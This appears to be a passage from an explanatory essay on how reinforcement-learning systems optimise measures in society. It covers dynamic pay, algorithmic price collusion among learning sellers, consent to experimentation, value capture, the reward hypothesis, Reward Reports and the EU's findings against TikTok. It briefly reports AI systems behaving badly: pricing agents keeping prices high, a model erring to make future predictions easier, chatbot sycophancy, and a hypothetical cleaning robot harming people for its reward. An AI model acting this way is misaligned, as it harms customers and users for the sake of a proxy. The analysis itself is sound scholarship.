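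Uber's old fixed commission limited part of this conflict. When Uber took 25%, a £4 fare increase always gave the driver £3 more. The algorithm now sets fares and pay separately, so it can raise one without the other. Paying drivers for waiting would have a similar effect, because the company would bear a cost that drivers now bear. Laws on platform work can change such incentives without changing the algorithm.

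### For and against dynamic pay

*The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's 2026 report for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, calls for an end to dynamic pay. In the report, the term means pay that an algorithm sets job by job and may adjust to the individual worker. Sharp argues that workers can't plan around such pay, and that unions can't bargain over it because there is no rate to negotiate. The report also calls for reform of employment status and a right for unions to pool workers' data.

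The report's most serious charge is that dynamic pay works by continually testing how little people will accept. One delivery rider believed that anyone who kept accepting £3 jobs would keep being offered them. A system that tested people this way would be exploring, in the reinforcement learning sense, by varying their pay. The rider's account can't establish that this happens, because the rider saw only the offers and not the rule that set them. However, Uber's chief executive has told investors that the company is focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour.

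The report draws on interviews with 11 workers, which can show what unpredictable pay is like but not how common each experience is. A London driver reported working twelve hours a day instead of ten to make up for lower fares. A woman who drove in the Midlands avoided nights because she felt unsafe, so she missed the hours when pay was often highest. Her case is a problem for a simple defence of dynamic pay, because higher rates can attract only people who are free to respond to them.

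The economic case for dynamic pricing is that fixed prices work badly when drivers are scarce. Suppose 60 drivers are working, a typical trip takes 15 minutes and the nearest free driver is usually 5 minutes away. Each job then takes 20 minutes, and the fleet can complete 180 trips an hour. On a rainy evening, requests use up the nearby drivers, and the next one may be 20 minutes away. Each job then takes 35 minutes, and capacity falls to about 103 trips an hour even though more people want rides. Economists call this spiral a wild goose chase. A temporary price rise discourages some requests, keeps drivers closer to the remaining passengers and can bring more drivers out. Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that some people can no longer afford the ride.

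This is a good argument for letting prices vary with time and place. It is a much weaker argument for paying two drivers differently for the same job, or for taking a larger share of expensive trips. A company could raise fares on rainy evenings and still pass on a fixed share to the driver. A fixed and published share would meet much of the TUC's objection while keeping the benefits of surge pricing, which a ban on every kind of variable pay would lose.

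### Sellers that learn to charge more

Rawat describes field experiments, begun in 2018, in which a reinforcement learning system set the prices of thousands of products on Tmall, Alibaba's online shopping site. Its reward was revenue or profit per visitor. During a clearance of 500 luxury items, the system kept profit per visitor positive, while staff pricing similar items cut prices so far that they sold them at a loss. The company could not legally show different customers different prices at the same time, so the experiments compared similar products rather than randomly chosen shoppers.

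Such a system treats the rest of the market as part of its environment. If rival sellers also use learning systems, each system learns partly from the others' prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by having simulated sellers compete repeatedly.

The main version had two sellers, each using Q-learning. In every round, each seller chose one of 15 prices. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round, and the reward was the seller's own profit. The sellers began by choosing prices at random and gradually experimented less. They could not message each other, and they had no instructions to cooperate and no information about how the market worked.

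Nearly all the pairs settled into stable behaviour, with prices above the competitive level. Depending on the learning settings, average profits reached 70% to 90% on a scale where 0% is the profit sellers would make under ordinary competition and 100% is the profit they would make as a single monopoly. The effect weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial.

Calvano and colleagues attribute this to punishment. When they forced one seller to cut its price for one round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. To see how this could discourage price cuts, suppose, with invented figures, that each seller earns 10 a round at the high price. A seller that undercuts earns 14 once, then 5 in each of the next two rounds while the other retaliates, and then 10 again. Over those first three rounds it earns 24, instead of the 30 it would have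 earned by keeping its price high.

| Discount factor (γ) | Keep the high price (three rounds) | Undercut (three rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 23.3 |
| 0.35 | 14.7 | 16.4 |

A seller gains more from keeping its price high than from undercutting only if it gives enough weight to future profits. In the simulations, lowering that weight (the discount factor) from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the extra profit from more than 80% to 16%. The extra profit was also small when sellers could not remember past prices and so could not punish rivals for undercutting.

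In these markets the systems are rewarded for profit, which is exactly what each seller wants, so there is no gap between the measure and the goal. The harm falls on customers, whose money provides the profit, and measuring profit more accurately would not help them.

### Is it really punishment?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and found similarly high prices, on average about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. They then stopped the learning and tested how the trained sellers behaved.

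After a forced price cut, the other seller lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. But it also did so in 960 pairs after a forced price increase, which the theory gives no reason to punish. The retaliation was also a poor deterrent, because although a single round of undercutting lost money in 92% of pairs, the best possible response to the other seller's fixed behaviour raised profits by 17.5% on average. The sellers had not learned how to gain by departing from their high prices, much as the video app that had stopped showing the news clip never learned the clip's true value.

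Customers pay the same high price whether or not the threat of punishment deters sellers from cutting it, but the cause matters more to regulators. Clark and Ershov (2023) suggest in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets and flag any that punishes rivals for cutting prices. Such a test could miss some of the software that produces high prices if those prices can arise without effective punishment.

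*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler systems can also reach high prices without threats, by misjudging demand. In its set-up, firms first try out random prices, then estimate how sales respond as if they had no competitors, and then set the price that looks best. Calvano and colleagues mention an earlier version of this idea, in which a program that ignores its rivals underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price. Suppose a shop raises its price by £1 at the same time as a rival does, and loses 5 customers. It would have lost 20 if it had raised its price alone. A program that doesn't record the rival's price will conclude that customers hardly care about a £1 rise, and will set its price too high.

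### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared stations before and after they appeared to adopt it. (A summary by Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, has the same title.) Germany requires stations to disclose their petrol prices, which gave the researchers detailed data and also lets pricing software track every competitor.

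Stations do not announce that they use such software, so the team inferred it from their behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed sharply within four weeks: how often it changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to the weather. About 20% of stations met this test. Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their profits. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would adopt it, assuming that head offices drive the decision.

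Adopting the software raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by about 15%. There was no such increase at stations without local competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40% compared with places where none had. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand predictions or less waste should also have benefited stations with no rivals.

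Petrol stations in markets where everyone had adopted also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The simulated sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested lowered their prices after either. The stations' behaviour therefore looks more like real deterrence, although ordinary price matching would look the same.

The study cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the increase. Software companies say their products learn from past results but reveal little about how, and the researchers did not know which product any station used. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence that the companies involved acted anticompetitively. There is similar evidence from other markets. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Brown and MacKay found that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster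 pricing technology, and Musolff found patterns on Amazon consistent with sellers coordinating without an agreement.

### Too slow or too fragile?

Sceptics can reply that the simulated sellers learn far too slowly to matter. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German petrol prices change about once an hour, and at that pace the sellers would take 97 years to settle. Margins in Germany rose within a few years, so basic Q-learning that started from scratch in the live market can't explain the rise.

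The objection is strong against Q-learning but weaker against pricing algorithms in general. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning because it is simple to analyse, and report that prices began to rise long before the sellers settled. The 2026 paper studies more advanced algorithms that, unlike Q-learning, use the fact that similar prices have similar effects. In some but not all runs, they were much faster at learning to keep prices high.

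A company could also save time by training its software in a simulator before using it. But software that learned with one partner may not cooperate with another. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from separate training runs and kept their behaviour fixed, the increase in prices above the competitive level shrank by 80%. Calvano and colleagues had earlier let re-paired sellers keep learning, and profits fell from 85% to about 20% on their scale before partly recovering. The recovery took tens of thousands of rounds, or more than a year if prices are set hourly. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), which reviews this research, adds that high prices can give way to competition if the sellers' experiments favour low prices.

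However, the fragility depends on the design. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which sellers that could observe only their own last price kept prices high even with unfamiliar partners. Because these sellers had less information about the rival, they had less to over-learn about any one partner.

The objection also matters less if competitors buy their software from the same company, because the software may then be competing against copies of itself rather than different programs. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites work by Cao and Hu showing that a shared AI model can push prices above the competitive level. In the United States, tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage by 2023, alleging that its software, which recommends rents, helped landlords coordinate. Nobody knows how many German petrol stations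 share a supplier, and Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software to find out.

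## Arguments over how far people may be steered

People object to learning systems that make them lose money, such as pricing software that overcharges a shopper. They also object to systems that cost them nothing, and sometimes to systems whose results they like. They may object that nobody asked them, that the system optimises a number instead of what they care about, or that a company has made a decision that belongs to the public.

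### Experiments without consent

Critics argue that a reinforcement learning (RL) system that explores is experimenting on people, and that hardly any users have knowingly given the consent such experiments need. Ethicists wrote rules for medical research after Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men's syphilis untreated for decades. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without comparable checks. Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, consider the question urgent because systems that experiment automatically are reaching services that whole populations depend on, such as transport. Nobody can opt out of a city's traffic lights the way they can delete a video app.

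The usual reply is that shops, advertisers and teachers have always tried things on people to see what works. An organisation that doesn't experiment still imposes a policy on everyone, without finding out whether it is any good. Public objections to experiments may also be inconsistent. MindBlog's *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them* (2019) summarises 16 studies by Meyer and colleagues, with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone either of two untested policies, but disapproved of assigning the two at random to compare them. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes one scenario, in which a hospital director could print safety rules on doctors' badges, print them on posters, or test which of the two led to fewer infections. Participants rated such tests the least appropriate choice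 in nearly every scenario.

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) disputes this finding. They report that the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested once they corrected a problem in the statistical analysis. In their own research, people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. Comparing average ratings can suggest otherwise. Suppose half of the respondents give the badge 5 points and the poster 3, and the other half do the reverse, so each policy averages 4. If everyone gives the experiment 3, its average is lower than either policy's, although nobody rated it below the policy they liked less.

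If people do judge an experiment by its worst condition, an operator should explore only among options that it could fairly impose on everyone. It could test different badges or posters, for example, but it should not have a chatbot endorse a user's delusion, even rarely, to see whether the conversation continues.

This rule doesn't settle the whole question of consent. Unlike the hospital's test, which ends and produces a fact about posters, a recommender keeps exploring and uses what it learns about each person to influence that person. The comparison with teaching is also weaker than it looks, because pupils and parents usually know what a teacher is trying to achieve.

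### Taking on a measure as one's own aim

Teachers and friends change what people want, so influence alone can't be the problem. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) recalls learning to love jazz from a friend, who would probably have been very disappointed if Nguyen still valued exactly the same things in it ten years later. On this view, good influence gives people a starting point they can adapt.

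*Value capture* is Nguyen's term for what happens when a simplified version of someone's values comes to dominate their decisions without the person adapting it. The person's own values are rich, subtle or still forming, and an institution or a device supplies the simplified version, typically as a number. Nguyen describes a couple who wore step counters on a long European holiday. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners with friends when they were short of their daily goal.

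People can use a number or respond to an incentive without undergoing value capture. A person who counts steps to get fit, and checks after a few months whether they feel any better, still judges the count by their own goal. When a magazine began ranking American law schools, administrators responded to an incentive, because they had to chase the ranking to keep students and donors, whatever they privately valued. Many applicants, however, underwent value capture. They came to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake and stopped asking what kind of legal education would suit them. By the same test, the Polish party that posted more negative material on Facebook was responding to an incentive. It would be a case of value capture if its members came to believe that the purpose of politics was to collect comments.

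People come to pursue numbers they can see, such as likes and follower counts, while the reward a recommender optimises is usually hidden from them. The two can still reinforce each other. If people post more to raise their like counts, a company that optimises engagement has a reason to keep those counts prominent.

Many people consent to value capture. They buy a step counter because they want the motivation, so the device may seem to give them more control over their lives. Nguyen leaves open whether value capture violates autonomy, and objects instead that the values may not fit the person. People find out what suits them by living with a goal for a while and adjusting it. Nguyen was miserable when aiming for ever harder rock climbs, but enjoyed climbing when the goal became elegant movement. A wearer can't adjust a step counter in this way, because they can't change what counts as a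 step. Nguyen compares the choice to a software licence, which people can only accept or refuse as a whole.

Defenders of metrics can reply that metrics are useful because of this rigidity. Officials in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support a family. Hides were larger where the soil was poor, so only local people could say how big one was. A distant official can check a measurement in acres because an acre is the same size everywhere. Common measures also help powerless people hold a company to account. The Oxford researchers could show how long Uber drivers waited for work only because they counted every driver's hours the same way.

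Nguyen accepts that shared targets for carbon emissions and vaccination are worth having despite their drawbacks, but sees less to gain from everyone sharing one idea of fitness. Nguyen proposes "value federalism", in which some values are set for whole societies, some by communities and some by individuals.

Demanding accountability can also do harm. *The Limits of Data* (Nguyen, 2024) describes planners considering an overpass, who can easily find data on faster commutes but not on how a wall through a neighbourhood might weaken its community. They therefore tend to leave that harm out of the decision. *Transparency is Surveillance*, also by Nguyen, develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that people who must justify themselves publicly may hide their real reasons and invent more presentable ones. These are good reasons to be careful about turning a number into a target, but they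 give little reason not to collect it, since a regulator can examine drivers' waiting hours without anyone giving each driver a score to improve.

### Power over shared places

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that technology companies collect far more data about people than their services need, use it to predict what people will do, and sell access to those predictions. She argues that competition pushes companies from observing people towards shaping them, because behaviour is easiest to predict when you have helped to cause it. The small test by Krueger and colleagues, in which some models made an error now to make their next prediction easier, shows a similar incentive inside a learning system. Gilbert and colleagues draw on Zuboff when they warn that gathering the data RL needs in human settings can reduce people's privacy and autonomy.

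A sceptic can reply that the argument depends on the shaping working, and that companies selling influence have an incentive to exaggerate it. The effects that companies and researchers have measured in feeds so far are mostly modest, which weakens the claim that companies can steer people at will. But small effects across a billion users still give one company an unusual amount of influence, and people can reasonably object to an attempt to manipulate them even if it fails.

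*Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (Gilbert, 2021) examines a different kind of power, that of deciding what a shared activity is for. Its main example is a company whose self-driving cars come to dominate a city. Societies repair potholes at public expense, put up with rude driving and prosecute manslaughter, but an RL system needs all of these on a single numerical scale. If a company sets that scale for a whole city, it decides how much damage, delay and danger the public must accept in exchange for its service. Its cars might, for example, wear out certain streets because the system has learned that they are efficient routes.

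The company also decides what its cars can detect. At a four-way stop, human drivers use eye contact, hand gestures and horns, while a self-driving car might register only the distance to other vehicles. Engineers could improve the car, or the city could change the street and how people behave on it. Gilbert quotes the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who suggested working with government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" rather than building cars that can cope with someone on a pogo stick. There is a precedent in the United States, where pedestrians came to be treated as obstacles as cars spread, and had largely given up control of the streets by the 1930s. Gilbert fears that public agencies would end up redesigning roads around one company's sensors.

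Gilbert and colleagues apply similar reasoning to public conversation. They argue that an RL recommender could make people easier to engage instead of finding things that engage them, and that it would take over work that editors used to do. Both arguments are forecasts. The history of jaywalking shows that a technology can change what a street is for, but it doesn't show that RL will change it again.

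The best reply is that public bodies could use the same methods for public ends. Gilbert and colleagues (2022) suggest that RL could coordinate traffic across a city and help power grids cope with variable supplies and electric cars. A city could spend the savings on street lighting or on cheaper energy for poorer residents. Google had already used RL to manage cooling in its data centres, within safety limits set by human operators.

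Setting a reward could also make existing priorities visible. An ordinary traffic light already favours either drivers or pedestrians, but nobody has to write down by how much. Suppose that a longer green light saves 40 drivers 6 seconds each and delays 10 pedestrians by 20 seconds each. If everyone's time counts equally, the longer green is better, because it saves drivers 240 seconds in total and delays pedestrians by 200. If the council decides that a second spent standing in the rain counts one and a half times as much, the pedestrians' delay counts as 300 seconds and the light should change sooner.

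Gilbert's worry about sensors would still apply if the system were publicly owned. A junction that detects only cars will keep the light green for them however many pedestrians are waiting. A system with a public purpose could also be used badly. Gilbert and colleagues note that a system able to distribute electricity more fairly could just as easily cut off homes when demand is high.

### Information and the setting it came from

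*Contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy by the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum, holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. If a patient tells a doctor how much they drink, the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer, even though the information is no longer secret. Gilbert's dissertation suggests using the theory to set limits on what an RL system may optimise, by asking what a setting is for and who may pass which information to whom.

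The theory matters most for systems with long horizons. An app may need little more than the last few videos to predict the next click, but predicting whether someone will still be using it in three months is easier with information about a new job, a breakup or worsening sleep. People usually reveal such things elsewhere, for other purposes. Gilbert and colleagues add that many of the norms are unwritten, so a designer can't give the system a list of them, and a breach may be hard to trace.

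How far ahead a system counts reward, its horizon, is a separate design choice from what it observes. Kuaishou's feed used its own records of people's activity to bring them back sooner, and a company doesn't need to buy medical data to count later visits. Designers could therefore often respect contextual integrity by restricting what the system observes while keeping a long horizon. But the longer the horizon, the more valuable outside information becomes, and the more tempting it is to collect. Even without outside information, an app can infer private facts from its own records.

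A deeper objection is that existing norms may be bad or may not exist. Norms of family privacy have protected violent husbands, and people have not yet settled what a chat assistant should remember about them. Nissenbaum's theory allows a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. This exception is sensible, but it requires people to agree on what the setting is for.

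### Can a goal be written as a reward?

The power to choose a reward would matter less if any goal could be accurately expressed as a reward. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If this is true, RL can in principle be used to pursue any goal.

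*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out when the hypothesis is true. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on those histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from the standard theory of rational choice. In the table, the example of justice and mercy comes from the paper, and the others are new.

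| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options can be ranked or judged equal | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order | Preferring a fair draw to simply choosing one of two equal claimants |
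| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of a death, however tiny, for a faster journey |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting a different kind of video each time |

When all five hold, the value of a history breaks down step by step:

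value of history = reward for first step + γ × value of the rest

Here γ may differ from one kind of step to another. The last condition makes this possible, and the video example shows how a goal can fail it. A viewer who wants variety may prefer a prank clip to a news clip, but prefer the news clip if they have just watched a prank. Putting a prank first reverses the order of the two options, which multiplying the gap between them by a factor between 0 and 1 can't do.

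Designers can repair some of these failures by having the system record more. If the state includes the previous clip, the reward can depend on whether the next one is different. If two drivers have an equal claim to a well-paid trip, the system can record whether it chose between them by a fair draw and earn reward for doing so. Recording more doesn't help someone who refuses to rank justice against mercy, or who won't trade any risk of death for speed, because giving that person's goal a reward changes the goal.

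*Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, claims that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In one of its examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness can do well only if it recognises dirty dishes, remembers where things go, and persuades young children to make less mess.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying everything that makes a mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. Somebody has to tell it what it must not do, and check those limits again when the family gets a parakeet. Glukhov accepts that a designer could build the limits into the reward, but points out that knowledge of them would still come from a person, not from the pursuit of cleanliness.

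This example is a weak objection to the claim about intelligence, since a robot that carried out such a plan would need considerable abilities. It is much stronger as a warning about using the reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that for every goal that meets their conditions, some reward expresses it, but no such theorem can establish that an engineer has chosen the right one. A family's wishes about its kitchen may well be coherent enough for a suitable reward to exist, but a reward for cleanliness would not express them.

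Critics of RL sometimes attack the claim that values can be formalised without distortion when their evidence concerns a different claim, that the things people measure are the things that matter. *Culture in the Code* (2026) separates the two by asking whether the second would hold even if the first were true. The price of a tree's timber accurately measures one thing about the tree, but it leaves out the air the tree cleans, the animals that live in it and what it means to people nearby. Gilbert argues similarly that even if a single function for good driving exists, nobody has written it down.

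### Who should choose the objective?

The theorem also assumes a single set of preferences, while a city or a social network contains many. Suppose a city must choose the main aim of a ride-hailing system. Riders rank short waits first, then drivers' pay, then quiet streets. Drivers rank pay first, then quiet streets, then short waits. Residents rank quiet streets first, then short waits, then pay. If the three groups are equal in size, two thirds of people prefer short waits to pay, two thirds prefer pay to quiet streets, and two thirds prefer quiet streets to short waits. Although each group's ranking is coherent, the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no reward can express them, however much data the city collects about what people want.

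Somebody therefore has to decide. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) observes that a working recommender must eventually commit to particular measures, which involves trade-offs between the people affected, and that whoever defines the measures has considerable influence over what the system does. It suggests that several groups may need to take part in the choice. Gilbert likewise argues that people have to settle the purpose of a shared activity by deliberating, because computation alone can't settle it. However, deliberation is slow, and well-organised groups can dominate it. It also needs a way to reach a decision when the discussion ends, such as a vote, and the order in which people vote on the three aims could determine which one wins.

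Nguyen's value federalism offers a partial answer, which is to let the people affected by a decision make it. Listeners can choose the aims of their own playlists, and residents can choose the aims of the traffic signals at a local junction. Social media feeds are harder to place because they seem personal but can affect everyone. If enough people's feeds reward angry posts, publishers write more of them.

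Companies that try to optimise something better than engagement face the charge of paternalism. Critics argue that adults are entitled to spend an evening on prank videos, and that engineers who show them fewer for the sake of their wellbeing are substituting their own judgement for the viewers'. Designers do have discretion over what counts as valuable. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) presents a method for estimating how much people value what they see, and applies it to data from millions of Twitter users. The designer chooses one signal to anchor the estimate and decides how other behaviour relates to it. The paper acknowledges that these choices let the designer give "value" subtly different meanings.

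But engagement is also a measure that designers choose, and it isn't a neutral record of what people want. A service defers to people when it asks what they value and acts on their answers, or when it lets them limit their own use, as participants in the smartphone experiment chose to. A platform that shows fewer hostile posts to protect the people those posts attack isn't being paternalistic towards its readers, though it still has to justify restricting what they see.

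The charge of paternalism does hold when an operator overrides what an informed adult wants on reflection. If someone has thought about it and still wants three hours of prank videos a night, it is hard to see what gives a video company the authority to use a wellbeing score to withhold them. The company could instead set a time limit by default and let people switch it off. A default still steers people, because many never change it, but they can see it and refuse it, which they can't do with a hidden reward.

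## Disclosure and law aimed at what systems optimise

People can switch off a time limit they can see, but they usually don't know which measure a feed or matching system has learned to raise. A government can require the operator to disclose that measure, to let people opt out, or to study and reduce the harm. It can also forbid certain objectives. All of these are difficult because one recommender can serve many purposes.

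*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists sixteen objectives for a platform's recommendations. One, independent advice, is the benchmark, and the other fifteen may lead a platform to depart from it. Some bring in value immediately, such as taking a commission on other firms' sales, promoting the platform's own products, selling sponsored placements and learning what users like. Others do so later, such as keeping people engaged or making them depend on the company's other services. The rest include political influence, the public interest and the safety of the platform.

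A booking site may put a hotel at the top of its list because the hotel suits the traveller best, pays the highest commission, belongs to the site's owner or has bought the position. The site may also be testing whether this traveller likes expensive hotels. The traveller sees the same page in every case, and Franck and Peitz point out that the hotels often can't tell the difference either.

### Disclosing the objective

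*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that operators keep a public record of what a system optimises and why. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model and its test results at one moment. But a feed changes whenever engineers retrain it or people respond to it, so operators keep updating a Reward Report for as long as the system runs. The report has six parts. The entries in the last column of the table are invented for an imaginary video app.

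| Part | What the operator records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when this reward applies, whom to contact | In use since 1 March |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the horizon, the measures in the reward, other measures staff use, known ways of gaming the reward | Goal: viewers who are glad they watched. Reward: minutes watched. Also monitored: star ratings |
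| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, whose role it takes over, how people can contest its decisions | Takes over choices that editors used to make |
| Implementation | How engineers built the reward, what data they use, how often they retrain | Retrained every night |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how much they can show | Two-week trial on 1% of viewers |
| System maintenance | When staff will review the report, what would trigger an earlier review, a log of changes | Review every six months, or if the average rating falls below 3.5 stars |

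Suppose that in the second month viewing rises while the average rating falls from 3.9 stars to 3.4, which triggers a review. Staff add predicted stars to the reward and log the date, the change and the reason. A regulator who reads the log two years later can see that minutes watched once failed as a stand-in for satisfaction, and how long the company took to react. Gilbert and colleagues regard this log as the main difference from other kinds of documentation. They also suggest that a demand for an audit could be a trigger, if it comes from a group with the power to make one.

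The template requires operators to list the measures in the reward separately from the measures that staff use to tune the system. If operators had to list only the reward, a company could remove viewing time from it and still release whichever version of the feed people watch longest, without disclosing this. The template also has a place for measures that staff only monitor. If OpenAI had filled in that part before its April 2025 update, it might have noticed that it had no release test for sycophancy.

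The paper's main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Users could flag replies as biased or inappropriate, and engineers could use those flags in later versions. The researchers wrote the report with help from Meta's team, starting from the company's published documents. The report raises questions that those documents addressed only in scattered places or left open, such as whether Meta judges the chatbot by the length of its conversations, what output would lead Meta to take it offline, and who could veto its release. An appendix applies the template to MuZero (a game-playing system from DeepMind), MovieLens (film recommendations) and Project Flow (traffic control).

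These examples suggest that the template can fit very different systems. They are not evidence that companies will adopt it, because outside researchers led the writing of the BlenderBot report and Meta had little to lose from it. A Reward Report for a feed that earns billions from advertising would be a harder test. Writing one is voluntary, and an operator that values time spent on the feed over users' satisfaction has a reason to describe its goal vaguely.

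Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, requires a narrower kind of disclosure. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommenders and why some matter more than others. But these parameters are usually inputs, so two platforms that optimise for different things could publish almost the same list. For example, one feed might use viewing history, likes and location to predict how long someone will watch, while another might use them to predict whether the person will be glad they watched.

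### Letting people opt out

Opt-out laws let people leave a feed without anyone having to know what it optimises. Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to let people switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels a service has attached to them. Australia's government proposed in 2026 to let people opt out of social media algorithms. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) describes the government's "my feed, my way" initiative, which would offer a feed centred on friends, family and the pages a person follows.

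People who opt out get different feeds under these laws. TikTok announced in 2023 that Europeans who turned personalisation off would see videos popular locally and worldwide. They avoid being profiled, but popularity also measures what holds attention, so a prank that grips most viewers would do well in either feed. The Australian opt-out goes further because people choose the accounts they follow, although the resulting feed isn't automatically healthier. When researchers gave Facebook users a chronological feed in 2020, the users saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources.

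The switch may get little use. In an eNCA article, the communication lecturer Lisa Harrison cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would turn off personalised recommendations. This could mean that most people like personalised feeds, but it could also mean that they can't picture the alternative or expect a quieter feed to be dull. Harrison thinks they would find it dull.

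Suppose half of the people who say they would opt out actually do, which is 10 users in 100. The company still optimises the feed for the other 90, and publishers and political parties still write for them, so the 10 who opted out will see posts written to do well in that feed. An opt-out therefore protects people from having their own behaviour used to steer them, but it does little about changes in what others post.

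The timing of the choice matters too. People in the smartphone experiment used less social media when they could set binding limits in advance. If an app returned to the personalised feed each time it was opened, users would have to choose again just when they were most tempted. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, expects that the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act may require companies to offer effective controls for turning off autoplay and infinite scroll.

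### Duties to assess and reduce risk

The DSA's most demanding rules let a company choose what its recommender optimises, such as minutes watched, but make it responsible for some of the consequences. Under Article 34, very large platforms must regularly assess the systemic risks of their services, including how the design of their recommenders contributes to them. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

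The European Commission, which enforces these rules for the largest platforms, issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. One set, announced on 6 February in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that the app's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

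The second set, on 24 July, concerned children's accounts. Minors could make their accounts public, and TikTok could then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) calls on the company to show minors' posts by default only to users they have accepted, and to stop recommending those posts in the For You feed, the app's main stream of videos. This is a social boundary in the sense used earlier, because it would keep children's videos out of the feed however well they served its objective. TikTok replied that it would "continue to engage constructively with the Commission" (McNeil, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*, 2026).

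The third set deals most directly with what the feed optimises. On 6 November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more and more of a type of video once a person shows interest in it. The Commission says this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. Officials argued that hundreds of such videos in a row are harmful, even if a single one may not be.

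The Commission describes a proxy gap in TikTok's feed. According to passages from its press release in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the system treats repeated watching and liking as "positive signs of interest", even when the videos may be triggering for that person. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over the person's stated choice. Officials also told journalists that the button stops working after a while.

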